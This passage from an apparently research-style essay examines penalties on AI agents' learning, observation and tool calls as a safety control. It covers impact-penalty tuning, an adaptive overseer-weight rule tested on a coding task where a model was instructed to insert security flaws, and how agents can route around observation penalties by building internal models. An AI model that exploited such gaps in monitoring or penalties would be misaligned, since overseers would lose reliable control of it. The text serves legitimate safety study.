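Both columns have a safe range of penalties in which the agent does better than its default. But the penalty that gives the best result in the first column is disastrous in the second. To choose a penalty, designers would have to know how much their proxy overrates a plan they haven't noticed.

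Marklund and colleagues treat constraints on capability as a stopgap, because they also limit what the agent can achieve. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want, through feedback, its own questions and the environment. A penalty on all learning would apply to learning from all three sources.

### Turning the penalty down

Designers who can't calculate the right penalty could look for it by experiment. Armstrong and Levinstein considered this for their impact penalty. The designers would start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something that increases u.

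They don't think this is especially safe. Nobody knows roughly where the right μ lies, so the designers can't tell how small the steps should be. They might take a million steps while the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range on the next step and make the AI dangerous.

A learning penalty starts from a better position, since an agent that learns nothing can still act on its prior. The delivery agent takes route A however large c is. But the same jump can occur when the designers reduce the penalty. Suppose the agent has three plans, and consider two versions of the task:

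| Plan | Amount learned (L) | Utility, version 1 | Utility, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliver without looking anything up | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| read the road report | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| search every file in the company | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent maximises u − μL. In the first version, it starts reading the road report when μ falls below 0.20 and starts searching the files only when μ falls below 0.10, so the designers can choose a value in between that allows the report and blocks the search. In the second version, the agent delivers blind until μ falls below about 0.133, when searching the files becomes the best plan. Reading the road report would beat delivering blind only below 0.10, where searching the files is still better, so no value of μ makes the agent read the report.

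Here, a penalty can block dangerous learning and leave the agent useful only if the first unit of learning adds more utility than the later units do on average. Otherwise, the amount the agent chooses to learn jumps as the penalty changes, as it did when the agent could accept a larger penalty for a more accurate passer-by. In that case, no per-unit penalty can make the agent stop at the road report, but an information budget, which caps how much it can learn, can.

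The safe value of μ also depends on the stakes, so a value the designers found at one level may not work at another. If every utility in the first version is multiplied by ten, an agent with the tested μ of 0.15 goes straight to the files.

Armstrong and Levinstein's more basic worry is that no safe range exists at all. If an AI visibly does something, people may report and discuss it, which might influence economic policy or the development of AI. Any useful action could then count as a large impact, so the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. The same problem arises for learning when a task requires the dangerous knowledge. An agent that has to predict how inspectors will judge a design needs the model of human judgement that Kumar and Garrabrant would rather it lacked, and no value of μ allows the agent to use that model for the task while preventing its dangerous uses.

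Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the AI's answer out of the impact measure and penalizing everything else, since designers can usually describe the good they want from an AI better than all the harms they fear. They warn that this does nothing to make the answer itself safe. Designers of a learning penalty could similarly exempt questions to the user about what the user wants. That would save the farmer's field, but the agent could use the same channel to ask which route is open.

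### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Overman and Bayati replace the one-off search for a weight with a rule that keeps changing it. Several overseers, which can be small language models, score each action the agent might take. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a safe default. The agent maximises its utility minus λΔ. After each action the designers observe a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and update the weight:

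new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η sets the step size. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The weight stays steady at 19 harmless actions for every fully harmful one, which is a harm rate of 5%.

The guarantee is that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((Λ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

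where λ₀ is the starting weight and Λ is a weight at which the agent always takes the default. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has picked. It requires that the default is harmless, that the designers observe the losses, and that the starting weight isn't much above Λ.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but its size depends on the stakes. Overman and Bayati prove that a weight of B/κ is always enough to prevent harm, where B is the most utility the agent could gain over the default and κ is the smallest Δ of any harmful action. B grows with the rewards. In an example based on one of their proofs, a harmful action has a Δ of 1 and beats the default by 4. If the weight starts at zero, with α and η as above, the agent takes that action 43 times before the penalty outweighs the gain. If the action beats the default by 40, the agent takes it 422 times. Making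 the step size ten times as large brings this back to 43, so the designers still need to know the stakes to choose the step size.

The rule also finds the boundary by crossing it. During a run of safe actions, the weight keeps falling until something goes wrong, unless the designers set α to zero. Overman and Bayati say the method is better suited to controlling a long-run rate of violations than to preventing extremely rare catastrophes.

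A higher penalty weight deters the agent's next observation but doesn't remove what it learned from the last one. The harm from learning may also appear long afterwards. If the designers observe every loss within a fixed number of actions, the delay adds only that number divided by n to the bound. Without such a limit, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Their experiments penalize suspicious actions rather than learning, but they measure how much caution reduces the agent's usefulness. In one, a language model wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, with varying effort. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had told the model to insert. A weaker model reviewed each patch ten times, and the least thorough patch was the default.

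| Tolerated rate of flawed patches | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| default only | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| no penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rule kept close to its targets, but with a target of 5% the agent solved only about half as many problems as it did without a penalty. In a text adventure with ethical choices, a target of 15% lowered the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5% without a penalty to 12.7%, while the average reward stayed about the same (55.5, against 54.0 without a penalty). Overman and Bayati suggest that in this game the ethical choices were often also the rewarding ones. In the coding task, the patch most likely to work was the dangerous one.

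### Trained agents that pay to observe

The agents in the calculations so far weigh V against the penalty perfectly, but trained agents have to learn by trial and error what an observation is worth. Researchers have built several agents that are penalized for making observations, usually because real measurements are expensive. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) surveys this work and mentions materials design, medicine and deep-sea robots.

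Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per measurement. In one task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200. At every step it chooses whether to measure the state of the cart and pole. If it doesn't, it sees the last measurement again, marked as old.

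When measuring carried no penalty, the agent measured at every step. At each of the three nonzero penalties, it measured at every other step. Its reward after penalties was about 190, 180 and 170, which is what an agent would get by keeping the pole up for all 200 steps and measuring 100 times. The smallest penalty therefore halved the number of measurements without hurting performance, and tripling it did not reduce the number further. The researchers attribute this limit to their set-up, which gives the agent too little memory to go two steps without measuring.

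With a penalty of 0.3 per measurement, the agent skipped the measurements it could do without but still made the ones it needed. Stopping those would require a much larger penalty. If an agent that never measured kept the pole up for ten steps, making 100 measurements would still be worthwhile at any penalty below 1.90 per measurement.

The experiment varied the penalty and kept the reward at 1 per step. For an ideal maximiser, this is equivalent to varying the reward, because only the ratio of penalty to reward affects its choices. A trained agent may behave differently, since the size of the rewards can also affect how well it learns.

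In a second task, landing a spacecraft with a measurement penalty of 0.2, the agent concentrated its measurements where they mattered. It measured constantly at the start of a descent, then at every other step, and not at all near the landing zone. This cut its measurements by almost half. Agents with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier readings, cut theirs by more than half.

An agent can use memory or prediction in place of observation. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent learned to estimate the state, and as training went on it relied less and less on measurements that reduced its reward. This is useful if the aim is to save on laboratory equipment. But if designers want to limit what the agent knows, penalizing observation gives it a reason to build a better model of what they didn't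 want it to observe.

### Language models that pay to search

Developers penalize language-model agents for searches and other tool calls because calls take time and money. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes that each call's result stays in the model's context, so the model processes it again at every later turn.

The simplest penalty, c again, subtracts a fixed amount from the training reward for each call. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to use a translation tool, compares this with three alternatives and notes that a fixed penalty discourages calls equally for languages where the model needs the tool and languages where it doesn't. One alternative discourages calls only after the model has answered a question correctly without the tool in a set number of attempts. Similarly, *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest searches that have led to a good answer to each question and penalizes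 only searches beyond that number.

Both methods are designed to preserve the calls the model needs. A safety penalty, by contrast, often has to deter the agent from acquiring the knowledge that is most valuable to it, because that is the knowledge it has the strongest incentive to acquire.

The results of *ToolGate* (2026) look encouraging. *ToolGate* trains a separate gate to decide whether an agent answering questions about images may make the tool call it has proposed. With one model, calls fell from 2.73 to about 1.00 per question, while accuracy went from 70.83% to 71.15%. With a larger model, calls fell from 1.34 to 0.20 per question, and accuracy hardly changed.

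*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) offers a useful measure for such cases, the accuracy lost per call saved. This roughly estimates V per call, in units of accuracy. For the first ToolGate model it is approximately zero, so the calls the gate blocked were worth almost nothing on average, and even a tiny penalty should have deterred an ideal agent from making them. The result therefore doesn't show that agents can do without valuable calls.

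*CARE-PO* reports a case in which making fewer calls did reduce success. It trains models of three sizes and lets the people who deploy them choose how many calls the models make. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, five of its six settings raised the success rate and reduced the number of calls compared with the original model. The sixth matched the original's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other benchmarks, the setting that used the fewest calls made about a quarter to a half as many as the original models. The models with 27 billion and 4 billion parameters did as well as before or better, but the 9-billion-parameter model became less successful.

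In the same work, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward almost stopped making calls partway through training. This may be because a model that has almost stopped searching no longer gets examples of worthwhile searches, so training can't correct it. An ideal agent would have resumed searching wherever V exceeded the penalty, but a trained one can end up in the state that Armstrong and Levinstein's designers start from, even with a penalty that is too low in theory to have this effect.

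None of these comparisons multiplies the reward for a correct answer while holding the penalty fixed, which would directly test for a break-even stake. *LightSearcher*, for example, scores the accuracy of each answer between 0 and 1, so a question about a film has the same maximum reward as one about a drug overdose. A model trained this way has had no chance to learn to search more when more depends on the answer. Developers would have to measure whether it does so anyway when a user tells it that a life is at risk.
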